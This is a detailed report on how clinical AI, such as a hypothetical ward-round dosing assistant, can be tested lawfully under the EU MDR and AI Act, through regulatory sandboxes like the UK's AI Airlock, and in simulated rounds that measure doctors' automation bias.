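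The exemption covers new devices, changes to existing devices, and combinations of existing devices. A hospital could therefore build its own ward-round assistant on a language model from an outside supplier. It would have to explain why certified dosing software does not meet its needs, and document the performance of a model that the supplier may change without asking. The exemption would not apply if a vendor built the assistant and the hospital only installed it.

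Even with the exemption, a hospital's own system can be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. A hospital that built a tool to triage emergency patients would be the provider of a high-risk system from December 2027.

### The AI Act's exclusion for research

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes two kinds of research, and the July 2026 amendment left the text of both exclusions unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the full text with the changes marked.

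One paragraph excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This would cover a model that a university builds to study how software misreads drug charts, but not the ward-round assistant, which its manufacturer wants doctors to use in treating patients.

The other paragraph excludes from the AI Act research, testing and development on any AI system before it enters the market or goes into service. This covers most of what the assistant's developers do in the early years, including adapting the model, running it on last year's charts, and trying it with doctors in a meeting room. The Act requires no approval or consent for this work and sets no time limit on it. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

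A researcher cannot rely on this exclusion to run the assistant on a working ward. It does not cover real-world testing, and it affects only the AI Act. The MDR, data protection law and national research law still apply, and the paragraph containing the exclusion requires researchers to follow other EU law.

The exclusion will matter more to device developers from August 2028, when the duties for high-risk systems begin. Without it, a developer might have to meet the rules on training data and automatic logs for a prototype that has not left the laboratory.

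### Real-world testing under Articles 60 and 61

The AI Act has its own procedure for tests outside the laboratory, set out in Article 60. The article originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. The EU then extended it to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the MDR. That amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 60 began to apply.

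The provider writes a real-world testing plan that sets out the test's aims, methods, place, people, period and monitoring. It submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise approval by silence. The provider must also register the test in an EU database and sign an agreement with the hospital on who is responsible for what.

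Article 61 deals with consent. Before the test, each subject must be clearly told its aims, conditions and expected duration, how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded, and that they may refuse or leave without explanation. A subject who withdraws may ask the provider to delete their personal data immediately and permanently. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement. Unlike the MDR, Article 60 has no emergency rule that lets a team seek consent afterwards, which makes it awkward for testing triage software on unconscious patients.

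The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months after notifying the authority and explaining why it needs more time. A clinical investigation under the MDR has no such limit, so the AI Act could cut short a study that needs patients from two winters.

People must also be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The assistant meets this condition as long as it only suggests doses and a doctor decides. A version that changed the drug chart by itself would be much harder to justify, since a nurse might give the dose before anyone reviewed it. The condition covers the system's output but not its consequences, such as a wrong dose that the patient has already swallowed.

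During the test, qualified people at the provider and at the hospital must oversee the system. The authority may inspect without notice. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and either reduce the risk at once or suspend or end the test. The provider remains liable for any damage. A provider that joins a regulatory sandbox can instead test under the supervision of the authority that runs the sandbox.

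### What Article 60 leaves of the MDR's requirements

Article 60 leaves the MDR's requirements in place. It applies "without prejudice" to other EU or national law on testing such products, and the amendment's preamble repeats this. A supervised live pilot of the assistant is therefore still a clinical investigation. It needs an application to the device authority and an ethics review, even if the market surveillance authority has approved it.

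It is less clear whether the manufacturer now needs both approvals. In its 2025 guidance on the two laws, MDCG took the view that an MDR clinical investigation will typically count as real-world testing. Osborne Clarke took this to mean that manufacturers may run such studies under the MDR's rules without applying the full set of AI Act obligations. A legal commentary on Mondaq went further, stating that the AI Act adds no new requirements for clinical investigations. All three views predate the amendment that extended Article 60 to devices in general.

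The amended article allows providers of medical devices to test "in accordance with this Article", which suggests that its conditions apply in addition to the MDR's. If so, the assistant's sponsor would need approval from the device authority, the ethics committee and the market surveillance authority, and could test for at most a year. MDCG's older view is that compliance with the MDR is enough. That view seems more sensible, because the preamble presents the change as a way to foster innovation, and a second approval for the same study would hinder it. Until MDCG or the Commission confirms it, a careful sponsor will ask both authorities in writing which view applies.

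Article 60 covers high-risk systems, but the rule that classes medical devices as high-risk does not apply until August 2028, so a manufacturer could argue that Article 60 does not bind it before then. Some countries have also been slow to set up the authorities that the AI Act requires, and 30 days without a reply means little where no office exists to receive the plan.

The extension gives device makers less than it seems to, because the MDR already allowed them to gather evidence in real conditions before market entry through a clinical investigation. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* (2025) described the Commission's proposed extension as particularly relevant for makers of AI devices, who could use it to gather such evidence, and MedTech Europe welcomed it. The extension does give manufacturers certainty under the AI Act, which does not treat a test that meets the conditions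 as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. From August 2028, a version under test will therefore not have to meet all the high-risk duties first.

### Tests that cannot affect care

The legal position is simpler when the system's output cannot reach anyone who is treating the patient.

Testing an uncertified system on data from earlier care is the most clearly lawful option. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, the MDCG does not consider such retrospective studies to be clinical investigations under the MDR. The AI Act's research exclusion also covers them.

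Whether a simulated round counts as a clinical investigation depends slightly on its design, because the doctors taking part are human subjects too. MDCG addresses this question under usability tests, which check how people handle a device. The classification depends on the test's purpose and how far it exposes people to the device. According to RegDesk, manufacturers should limit the exposure to risk and write down why a test falls outside the definition. Doctors who discuss invented patients around a table face almost none of the risks of a dosing device, so the justification should take about a page. The AI Act is no obstacle either, because its definition of real-world testing excludes simulated environments.

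Silent trials are harder to classify under the MDR. The assistant reads the records of patients who are on the ward now, and the team measures its performance. Whether those patients are "subjects" is debatable when the team only reads data from their routine care. A strict authority could conclude that they are, and would then apply Article 62 or Article 82. The argument for treating the trial as a clinical investigation is much stronger if the team orders extra blood tests or asks patients questions for the study.

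The AI Act also leaves unclear whether a silent trial counts as real-world testing, but it probably does not. Although the trial takes place outside a laboratory, the Act's definition refers to testing a system "for its intended purpose". The assistant's purpose is to inform doctors, which it cannot do while its suggestions are hidden. The condition that people can disregard the output also makes little sense if nobody sees it. This matters because Article 60 would otherwise oblige the team to obtain consent from every patient whose record the assistant reads.

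In either case, the output has to stay hidden. If a researcher notices a dangerous overdose in the hidden file and calls the ward, the system has influenced care, and the study no longer matches what the ethics committee approved. Teams should therefore agree with the committee in advance how they will respond, and ask the device authority how it classifies the trial.

Data protection law applies to all tests with real patients' records. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits scientific research with safeguards. These research laws differ between countries, so a hospital in one country may use old records without asking patients, while a hospital in another must ask them first. The regulation still applies if names are replaced with codes. Doctors' notes are especially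 hard to make anonymous, because a rare disease and a date of admission can identify a patient. If the developer runs the language model on its own servers, the hospital also needs a contract that limits what the developer may do with the notes.

Ethics review likewise depends on national law and is usually lighter for studies that cannot affect treatment. Reviewers of patient studies may overlook that a simulated round recording which doctors missed a wrong dose also measures employees' performance. Schönfelder and colleagues point out that employee representatives can have a say when an employer adopts systems that monitor staff behaviour or performance, citing German works constitution law as an example. Researchers can avoid most of this difficulty by reporting only group results and keeping individual scores from managers.

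These remaining duties are modest compared with those for a live study. For a simulated round with invented cases, the team needs no patient data, no application to the device authority and no insurance for injured patients. It needs consent only from a few doctors, not from every patient on the ward. It can also replace the language model and repeat the session the next day, whereas the sponsor of a clinical investigation might have to wait 38 days to make such a change. Developers short of time and money understandably begin with these tests, and some may be tempted to stop there. The legal requirements are light because the system's advice cannot harm a patient during the test, but this also means the test cannot measure how often that advice would do harm.

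### The routes applied to the ward-round assistant

The table assumes that the assistant is in class IIb and has no CE marking. Data protection law applies wherever the team uses real records. The table has no row for the AI Act's research exclusion, because the exclusion only exempts tests on past records, simulated rounds and, probably, silent trials from the Act.

| Route | What the team could do | Who approves | Consent | Time limit |
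|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Run the assistant on last year's charts on an isolated server | No device or AI authority; ethics committee where national law requires it | Depends on national research law | None in the MDR or AI Act |
| Simulated round | Let doctors and a pharmacist work through closed or invented cases | As for past records; the manufacturer documents why this is not a clinical investigation | From the staff who take part | None in the MDR or AI Act |
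| Silent trial | Save each morning's suggestions to a file that the ward cannot open | Usually the ethics committee; also the device authority if it sees a clinical investigation | Depends on national law and on how the authority classifies the trial | Set by the study plan |
| Clinical investigation for certification (MDR, Articles 62 to 81) | Show suggestions to chosen consultants and use the results for the CE marking | Device authority, with ethics review | Written, from each patient | Set by the study plan |
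| Other clinical investigation (MDR, Article 82) | Study whether doctors follow the suggestions, with no plan to sell | Ethics committee, plus any body that national law adds | Informed, from each patient | Set by the study plan or national law |
| Real-world testing (AI Act, Article 60) | Run the same live pilot; the MDR's rules still apply | Market surveillance authority, in some countries by 30 days' silence | Informed, from each patient | Six months, plus up to six more |
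| In-house use (MDR, Article 5(5)) | Use it in routine care, if the hospital built it and no equivalent product meets the need | Nobody in advance; the authority can inspect and restrict | No research consent | None while the conditions hold |

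## What happens in a regulatory sandbox for clinical AI?

The manufacturer of the ward-round assistant can also ask a public authority to supervise its tests in an AI regulatory sandbox, created under Article 57 of the AI Act. Participants get advice on how the law applies to their product, some protection from fines, and a report they can show to a notified body. Joining a sandbox does not lift the MDR's bar on routine use, and a live pilot inside one still has to follow the MDR's rules for clinical investigations.

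### From application to exit report

The developer applies to the national authority that runs the sandbox. The European Commission must set the rules on admission. According to its online text of *Article 58*, these rules must cover eligibility, the application, monitoring, exit and the terms for participants, and must guarantee applicants a decision within three months.

The AI Act's preamble adds that participation should focus on points where the law is uncertain. *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article and its preamble, gives the example of when a change to a system requires a new conformity assessment. The assistant's manufacturer would like to know this because it may want to replace the language model every year. A firm that only wants to measure its software's accuracy probably has a weaker case for a place in a sandbox.

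The developer and the authority then agree on the sandbox plan. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, the plan must include appropriate safeguards. If the project involves real-world testing, the plan must also contain the testing plan that Article 60 would otherwise require as a separate document. For the assistant, the plan might start with two months of work on copied records and a few sessions with doctors. A live pilot with two consultants could follow once the ethics committee and, where required, the device authority have agreed to it.

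During testing, the authority helps the developer find risks to health and fundamental rights and judge whether the measures against them work. The data protection authority must be involved if the system processes personal data, and the device authority must be involved in matters within its remit. The preamble also lets the organisers bring in notified bodies and research laboratories. If a significant risk cannot be reduced effectively, the authority may suspend the test or end the developer's participation, and must then inform the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI.

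Article 59 of the AI Act also lets participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes, which is harder to do outside a sandbox. They may use the data to develop and test certain systems in the public interest, including systems for diagnosing and treating disease, but only if anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate, the data stay in an isolated environment, and the processing does not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. The assistant's developer could therefore use Article 59 to run the software on old charts, but not for a live pilot in which doses might change.

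At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and the lessons learned. If the developer asks, the authority also provides written proof of what the developer successfully completed. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take both documents "positively into account" and speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent.

The documents from a sandbox have limited use. They help show compliance with the AI Act, but the MDR still requires a separate clinical evaluation. Notified bodies will not check devices against the AI Act's high-risk requirements until close to August 2028. The exit report stays confidential unless both the developer and the authority agree to publish it, so a hospital considering the product may never see it.

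### Fines and liability

Participants who keep to the plan and its terms, and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, receive no administrative fines for breaching the AI Act. Protection under other laws depends on which authorities were involved. The manufacturer is also protected from MDR fines if the device authority actively supervised the assistant and gave guidance on complying with the MDR, but not if only the AI authority was involved.

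For now, this protection does little for most device makers, because their main duties under the AI Act have not begun and they can hardly breach them. Protection under the MDR and data protection law would be more useful, so a developer should check that the authorities for both have joined the project before testing starts.

Developers remain liable for any damage to third parties. If the assistant's advice leads to an overdose and the patient bleeds, the patient can claim compensation as they could outside the sandbox. The supervising authorities also keep their power to order corrections. Article 57's paragraph on fines mentions only providers, so it is unclear whether a hospital that breaks its own duties during a test can be fined.

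### National sandboxes and the common rules

Each member state originally had to have a sandbox running by August 2026, but the July amendment moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. A country may set up a sandbox jointly with others or join an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage.

Countries' preparations are uneven. Spain started early, creating a trial sandbox by decree in 2023. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has rehearsed the procedure in a simulated pilot and takes part in EUSAiR, an EU project that tries out sandboxes. National sandboxes can admit medical devices because Article 57 does not exclude them, but the article does not require any country to set up a sandbox specifically for health care.

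The AI Office may also open a sandbox at EU level, but it is hardly an option for device makers. It will cover certain systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, but the amendment excludes products under the MDR. A large AI company that built the ward-round assistant on its own model would still have to apply to a national sandbox.

The Commission's common sandbox rules are late. It published a draft and took comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). Under the draft, small firms would take part free of charge and authorities could recover costs from larger ones (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*). The EU's data protection supervisor sent formal comments in March (EDPS, 2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service wrote on 1 April that the Commission had not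 yet adopted any such rules. The July amendment then widened what they have to cover.

Technical standards are late as well. A sandbox authority is supposed to explain what the AI Act requires of a high-risk system, but most of the standards detailing those requirements do not exist yet. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliamentary Research Service keeps up to date. A developer that joins a sandbox in 2027 may therefore get the authority's best guess at what the Act requires.

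Member states have agreed on principles for regulatory sandboxes in every sector. The Commission proposed them in September 2026 as a non-binding Council recommendation. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argued that the proposal went beyond modest coordination and could help build a shared European innovation culture.

The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the Council, in an agreement announced on 4 December, asked countries to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability and confidentiality, and to plan how to stop experiments that could cause harm. The Council noted that some sandboxes can offer temporary exemptions from legal requirements. Article 57 of the AI Act gives no exemption from the MDR, although a pending reform of device law would create separate sandboxes.

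### A rehearsal in Groningen

University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands tested whether it should run a sandbox itself. Twenty experts in regulation, law, clinical work and technology worked through the procedure for software that supports proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy, and for a tool that predicts fractures. The hospital published the results in October 2025.

Both cases raised largely the same problems. Most came from uncertainty about how to comply with the MDR and the AI Act, for example when updating a model or monitoring it in use. The experts also had questions about CE marking, explaining a model's output, and connecting the software to the electronic health record.

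The group concluded that a sandbox at the hospital would be premature. It first wanted clearer guidelines and a mature internal process for checking AI systems against the law. The hospital could already deal with several of the problems through its procedures for in-house devices and its data infrastructure. It could learn little about the others from a sandbox until the rules became clearer. The experts saw more use for a national sandbox, especially for small companies without access to clinical data.

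The exercise involved one hospital and two products, so other institutions may reach a different conclusion. A small hospital without Groningen's legal and technical staff would have fewer procedures to rely on, but it would also find a sandbox harder to run. Only a competent authority can set up an Article 57 sandbox, so a hospital's own sandbox could not protect anyone from fines.

### The AI Airlock

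The AI Airlock is the UK's first regulatory sandbox for AI medical devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the device regulator, announced it in May 2024 and ran a pilot until March 2025. EU law does not apply to it, but it dealt only with clinical AI, and the MHRA has published an account of how it worked.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes how the regulator chose products for its sandbox. About 40 developers applied in two weeks. Each needed a product that was meant to be a medical device, was ready for testing and raised a difficulty under the current rules. Developers who wanted to test software had to bring their own data and test environment. MHRA shortlisted nine, chose five and lost one when the company became insolvent. The remaining four each had a case manager and met MHRA's team at least weekly during the winter.

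The pilot used three kinds of test. In simulation workshops, regulators, clinicians, engineers and lawyers discussed a specific problem. In virtual tests, the developer ran its software on real or synthetic data. In real-world tests, the software ran in a hospital on anonymised data from real patients, but nobody used its output to make decisions about those patients. The MHRA states that this last kind is not a clinical investigation. It resembles a silent trial, except that clinicians also helped to judge how well the product fitted their work.

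**Philips** used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic radiology reports because it wanted to know whether artificial data could help test medical AI. Human reviewers and automated methods, including another language model, then assessed the reports' quality. The MHRA was concerned about circularity, because a model that evaluates another model's text may share its errors and so approve them. It drew no final conclusion and recommended more research. Results from synthetic reports would be weak evidence about patients unless someone first showed that the reports resemble real ones in the ways that matter.

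AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline, which answers medical questions using guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. The software retrieves relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. On 436 questions, it produced no hallucinations (confident but false statements), while a baseline model produced 23, or about 5%.

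The result is encouraging, and the method could make the ward-round assistant safer. But the company provided the test environment, and the comparison was with a general model working without the guidelines, which is a weak baseline. An answer that matches the guideline can also be wrong for the patient, for example if the assistant quotes the guideline perfectly but applies it to an outdated kidney value.

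The report also uses "deterministic" loosely, to mean that repeated questions got highly similar answers, which may not be good enough when the answer is a dose. MHRA itself warns that hallucinations may be rare in tests before a product goes on sale, and wants stronger reporting afterwards.

OncoFlow makes software that recommends cancer treatments. The project examined how such a system can explain its recommendations and whether explanations reduce accuracy. The team tried plain-language statements, the model's own reasons for its output, and calculations of how much each input contributed to the result. Workshop participants found the methods promising but wanted clearer guidance from the regulator.

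*How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), an MHRA blog post on the pilot, reports that clinicians in a survey called explainability "extremely important" for trust. Their opinion doesn't show whether an explanation makes a doctor more likely to notice a wrong recommendation. A convincing explanation of a wrong dose might even do harm.

**Newton's Tree** tested FAMOS, a service that monitors other companies' AI devices in hospitals, in a trial covering two sites and 180 reports. The service looked for poor input data, drift (a change in a model's performance over time) and automation bias (clinicians relying too much on the AI). It found automation bias at one site, where fatigue, time pressure, distraction and level of experience all contributed.

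This was the pilot's most useful finding for patient safety because it concerned what clinicians did in a hospital. It shows that over-reliance can occur and that monitoring can detect it. But 180 reports from two sites cannot show how common over-reliance is elsewhere or how often it harms someone.

Alongside the tests, the teams compared each product with five to ten documents from the existing rules and looked for gaps, which ranged from unclear wording in guidance to omissions in legislation. MHRA based its recommendations on this work, including guidance on explainability and on monitoring devices in use. The recommendations went to a national commission on the regulation of AI in health care, which was due to publish a new framework in 2026.

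The pilot did not cover the question applicants raised most often, which was whether their product counts as a medical device. Three of the four companies had wanted to explore it, but MHRA had too little time and knew that other bodies were working on the subject.

The MHRA says the Airlock is not a route to market. A company that completes it still needs the same certification as any other, and the published tests are only a snapshot of each product's development. A second phase began in autumn 2025 with seven participants, among them the software company Tortus and NHS England's data platform. It covered AI in laboratory diagnostics, the scope of intended use, and products that change after approval under a plan agreed in advance. It was due to run until March 2026, slightly longer than the first phase, because that phase had been rushed.

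### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone much further. The US state can agree to temporarily relax its own rules for an AI company. In January 2026 it announced such an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot offers medical consultations. Doctronic's system was to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, without a doctor signing each one.

The agreement covered about 190 common drugs and excluded injections and drugs for pain or attention deficit disorder. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the system could renew prescriptions on its own.

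In the EU, this would be live deployment of an uncertified system, which no Article 57 authority could allow. Utah is also limited, because a state cannot waive federal law on medical devices.

Utah's scheme is the only one of these in which patients receive treatment on the system's decision, so it could produce the evidence that the others lack, depending on what the state and the company measure. The 250 checks measure how often doctors agree with the system, but renewal is usually the right decision, so a program that approved every request would probably score well. The checks that matter are the few where renewal would be a mistake, for example because the patient's kidneys have failed since the last prescription, and 250 cases may contain hardly any of those. Finding out whether patients came to harm also requires following them after they collect their tablets.

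### Knowledge about rules and evidence about patients

A sandbox mostly shows how rules apply to a product. The Groningen exercise ended with a list of legal and organisational uncertainties, and the Airlock pilot with recommendations for the regulator. Both are valuable, particularly to a developer that doesn't know whether a new language model requires a new certificate, but they are little help to a doctor judging whether the assistant's next suggestion is safe.

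A sandbox produces evidence about patients only through the studies run inside it. If the assistant's plan includes a clinical investigation with two consultants, the investigation will produce the same data, from the same small number of patients, as it would outside the sandbox. Supervision may improve the design and lead someone to stop the test sooner, but it does not add patients. A hospital considering a product that went through a sandbox should therefore ask for the exit report and check which study it describes.

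### Capacity, and reasons to join

*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three difficulties for member states: the capacity of their authorities, coordination, and attracting companies to the sandbox. An AI Act sandbox has to deal with a much wider range of risks than a financial technology sandbox, from health and safety to fundamental rights. The same national office might receive applications from a bank that scores loans and from the maker of the ward-round assistant, and few offices will have staff who understand both.

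In the Airlock, a specialised regulator, with help from the health service and the bodies that certify devices, took four products through testing in one winter, a tenth of the applications. A general AI authority in a small country, which has to serve every sector, may have room for only one or two medical products a year.

The European Parliamentary Research Service also warns that if some countries fund their sandboxes better than others, providers may seek out the less strict ones. For medical devices, the notified body offers some protection because it still has to assess the product. But it must also take the exit report into account, and a report from a lenient authority may look much like one from a strict authority.

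A company may have little reason to join a sandbox. Participation takes staff time, and the company has to show its product's weaknesses to authorities that keep their full powers over it. In return, it gets protection from AI Act fines it does not yet face and a report that may speed up one part of certification.

The number of applications to the Airlock suggests that some companies still want to take part. About 77% came from firms with at most 50 employees, and only two came from large enterprises. The MHRA thinks the application window may have been too short for large organisations with slow internal approval. Another likely reason is that large manufacturers have their own regulatory departments and can pay for a clinical investigation without help. For an eight-person company with an unsettled question about its product, a weekly meeting with the regulator may be worth more than the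 protection from fines and the exit report together.

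## How are simulated rounds designed, and what have they found?

A hospital can test whether its doctors notice a wrong dose by altering a few of the ward-round assistant's suggestions to make them dangerous before a simulated round. It doesn't need to join a regulatory sandbox to do this. The simulated round is the cheapest test open to an uncertified system that measures what doctors do with its advice.

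Some studies called "simulations" test only the AI. In some, the AI interviews a patient, played by an actor or another language model, and researchers grade its conclusions. In others, language models play the patient, the triage nurse and the specialists in an invented hospital, and no human takes part. A simulation can measure how often doctors accept a wrong suggestion only if real doctors take part.

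### Building a round for the ward-round assistant

Three doctors and a pharmacist can form a first impression of the assistant in an afternoon, but measuring its effects takes more structure. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether doctors prescribe more safely with the assistant than without it, and how often they accept a dangerous suggestion. It invites 16 doctors, one at a time, and gives each 12 cases.

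The cases come from last year's charts. The team copies each record as it stood at eight in the morning and removes everything written later, because a later note might reveal the answer. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) used a similar cutoff for 50 real cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, ending each one just before the diagnosis or the decisive test. Some of the twelve patients should need no change. If every chart contains a hidden problem, the doctors will soon start looking for one, which they have less reason to do on an ordinary morning.

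Before the first session, two specialists write down which doses would be acceptable for each patient and which would be dangerous. It is often unrealistic to ask them for a single right answer. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that intensive care doctors in London chose widely varying doses when given identical information about the same simulated patient.

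The assistant runs in a technical sandbox with read-only access to the twelve copied records, which use codes instead of names. When a doctor "prescribes", the order goes into a log file and never reaches the pharmacy. The researchers get a complete record of what each doctor saw and ordered.

Engineers can test the assistant in the same kind of environment before doctors take part. MedAgentBench, for example, tests language models on patient-specific tasks in a virtual record system that uses FHIR, the common standard for exchanging health data (reviewed in Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, *Doctorina MedBench*, 2026). A similar test would show whether the assistant finds the latest kidney value, but it would not reveal faults in the hospital's live connection, such as one that delays a potassium result by an hour.

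The team also has to decide whether the assistant answers live. Language models can respond differently to the same question, and their suppliers update them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, a study of doctors using ChatGPT, the researchers got consistent advice throughout their study period in 2023. When they repeated the prompts in May 2024, the chatbot sometimes suggested an urgent stress test within two to three days instead of the emergency department visit it had recommended earlier. If the team stores the suggestions in advance, every doctor sees the same advice for the same case, but nobody can ask the assistant a follow-up question.

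Junior and senior doctors take part, since they may react differently. None has helped build the assistant or treated these patients. A researcher plays the nurse and answers questions from a script, so every doctor can learn the same facts. The hospital could add a pharmacist, as on many real rounds, but the results would then describe the team rather than the doctor alone.

Each doctor gets six cases without the assistant, four with its genuine suggestions, and two with suggestions that contain errors the researchers planted. The researchers leave the genuine suggestions unedited, including any mistakes. The analysis has to separate the two kinds of assisted cases, because comparing all assisted cases with all unassisted ones would attribute the planted errors to the assistant.

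For each doctor separately, a computer randomly chooses which cases the doctor judges with the assistant and which without, and in what order. Otherwise the easy cases might all be assisted, or the assisted cases might all come last, when the doctors are tired. No doctor sees the same patient twice, since memory would influence the second decision. The rare-disease study instead accounted for differences between doctors by pairing physicians from the same department with similar experience, giving one of each pair the AI, and assigning both the same cases.

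Many studies use a simpler design, in which the doctor decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and may revise the decision. This gives a direct before-and-after comparison for every case. But doctors must form an opinion first, which a hurried doctor on a real round may not do, and some of the improvement may come from considering the case a second time rather than from the advice.

The seeded errors should be ones the assistant could plausibly make, and the team can collect them from its tests on past records. For example, a dose based on last month's kidney value looks reasonable until someone checks the date. The first assisted case always carries a correct suggestion, so doctors start with some trust in the tool. At the end, the team tells everyone which suggestions were false.

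Two pharmacists who were not in the room then score the final orders against the specialists' list. They do not know which orders came from assisted cases, so that their opinion of AI does not influence the marks. This works well for doses, which look the same whoever suggested them, but less well for written assessments, where a language model's thoroughness may reveal that it was used.

The main outcome is the number of dangerous orders. The team also needs to count both accepted errors and rejected good suggestions, because a doctor who rejects everything catches every error but gets no benefit from the assistant. Time per case and requests for senior help are worth recording too. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching what people do. In the London simulation, doctors' ratings of how useful they found the AI's explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at them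 (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*).

### The AI Clinician in a simulated intensive care unit

The London simulation grew out of work on the AI Clinician, a system that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Serious under- or overdosing of either can kill. Its developers trained the system on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients from a Boston database covering 2001 to 2012. For every four-hour block, it sorts a patient into one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each, according to the Imperial College London group's paper *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*.

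Safety work on the software came first. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment. The team then retrained the system with a penalty each time it broke a safety rule, which made it safer in the scenarios they tested, according to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*. This work did not establish how doctors would respond to any bad advice the system still gave.

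Festor and Nagendran's team recruited 38 intensive care doctors for the simulation. Each entered a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse, who was always played by the same researcher. The doctor examined the patient and named doses for the next hour. A screen then displayed the AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could revise the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Each doctor saw six patients. The AI's advice was safe for four of them, always including the first, and unsafe for the other two.

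The researchers wrote all of the advice, and none of it came from the AI Clinician. They told participants that the tool had done well on past data but had not been tested prospectively. The results therefore concern doctors' behaviour, not the AI Clinician's error rate.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% as the share of unsafe advice that doctors rejected, but this counts every request for a senior opinion as a rejection. That is generous, because doctors had asked for senior help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so a request was often routine and not a reaction to a dangerous dose. The share rose to 57% after unsafe advice, which suggests that the advice prompted some of the requests.

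In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave way and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had first stopped. Two people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the experiment found a way harm can occur that tests of software alone would miss.

Half of the participants also had usable data from eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with about 960 fixations compared with 700 when it was safe, but they did not clearly look more at the explanations. They also did not go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it gives manufacturers no evidence that explanations protect patients from a wrong dose.

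The biggest weakness is that the researchers defined unsafe advice as extreme under- or overdosing. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped. An intensive care doctor is likely to notice a huge dose of noradrenaline. A dose 40% too high for a patient with weak kidneys is harder to spot, and the ward-round assistant seems more likely to make that sort of mistake.

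After simulation, the developers planned to run the AI Clinician in two NHS trusts, at first without showing its output to the doctors on duty, according to MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. In the first of these studies, off-duty intensive care doctors looked at the output for batches of coded patient data. The next study was to put the system at the bedside in four intensive care units, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. The registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists 64 planned participants, a planned completion date of June 2023 and an unknown status. It was last updated in February 2023. In May 2025 the Imperial researchers were working with a Californian hospital on a version for children, according to Rosetrees' *New AI-based system to help treat paediatric patients in intensive care* (2025).

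### When the wrong advice looks plausible

Doctors did much worse in an experiment where the advice never looked absurd. In a study summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

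The gap between these radiologists and the Imperial doctors probably has more to do with the errors they were shown than with differences between the two groups. A mammogram rating that is off by a category or two can look reasonable, and a radiologist has no second source to check it against. A figure such as "83% of unsafe advice stopped" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the unsafe advice was, since a manufacturer could raise its score by planting more obvious errors.

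Researchers have since seeded errors in language model suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

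That average understates the effect of the errors because it includes three cases without any. If the doctors did as well as the comparison group on those three, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still. The comparison group also had AI advice, so the trial compares wrong advice with correct advice and cannot show whether misled doctors did worse than doctors with no AI.

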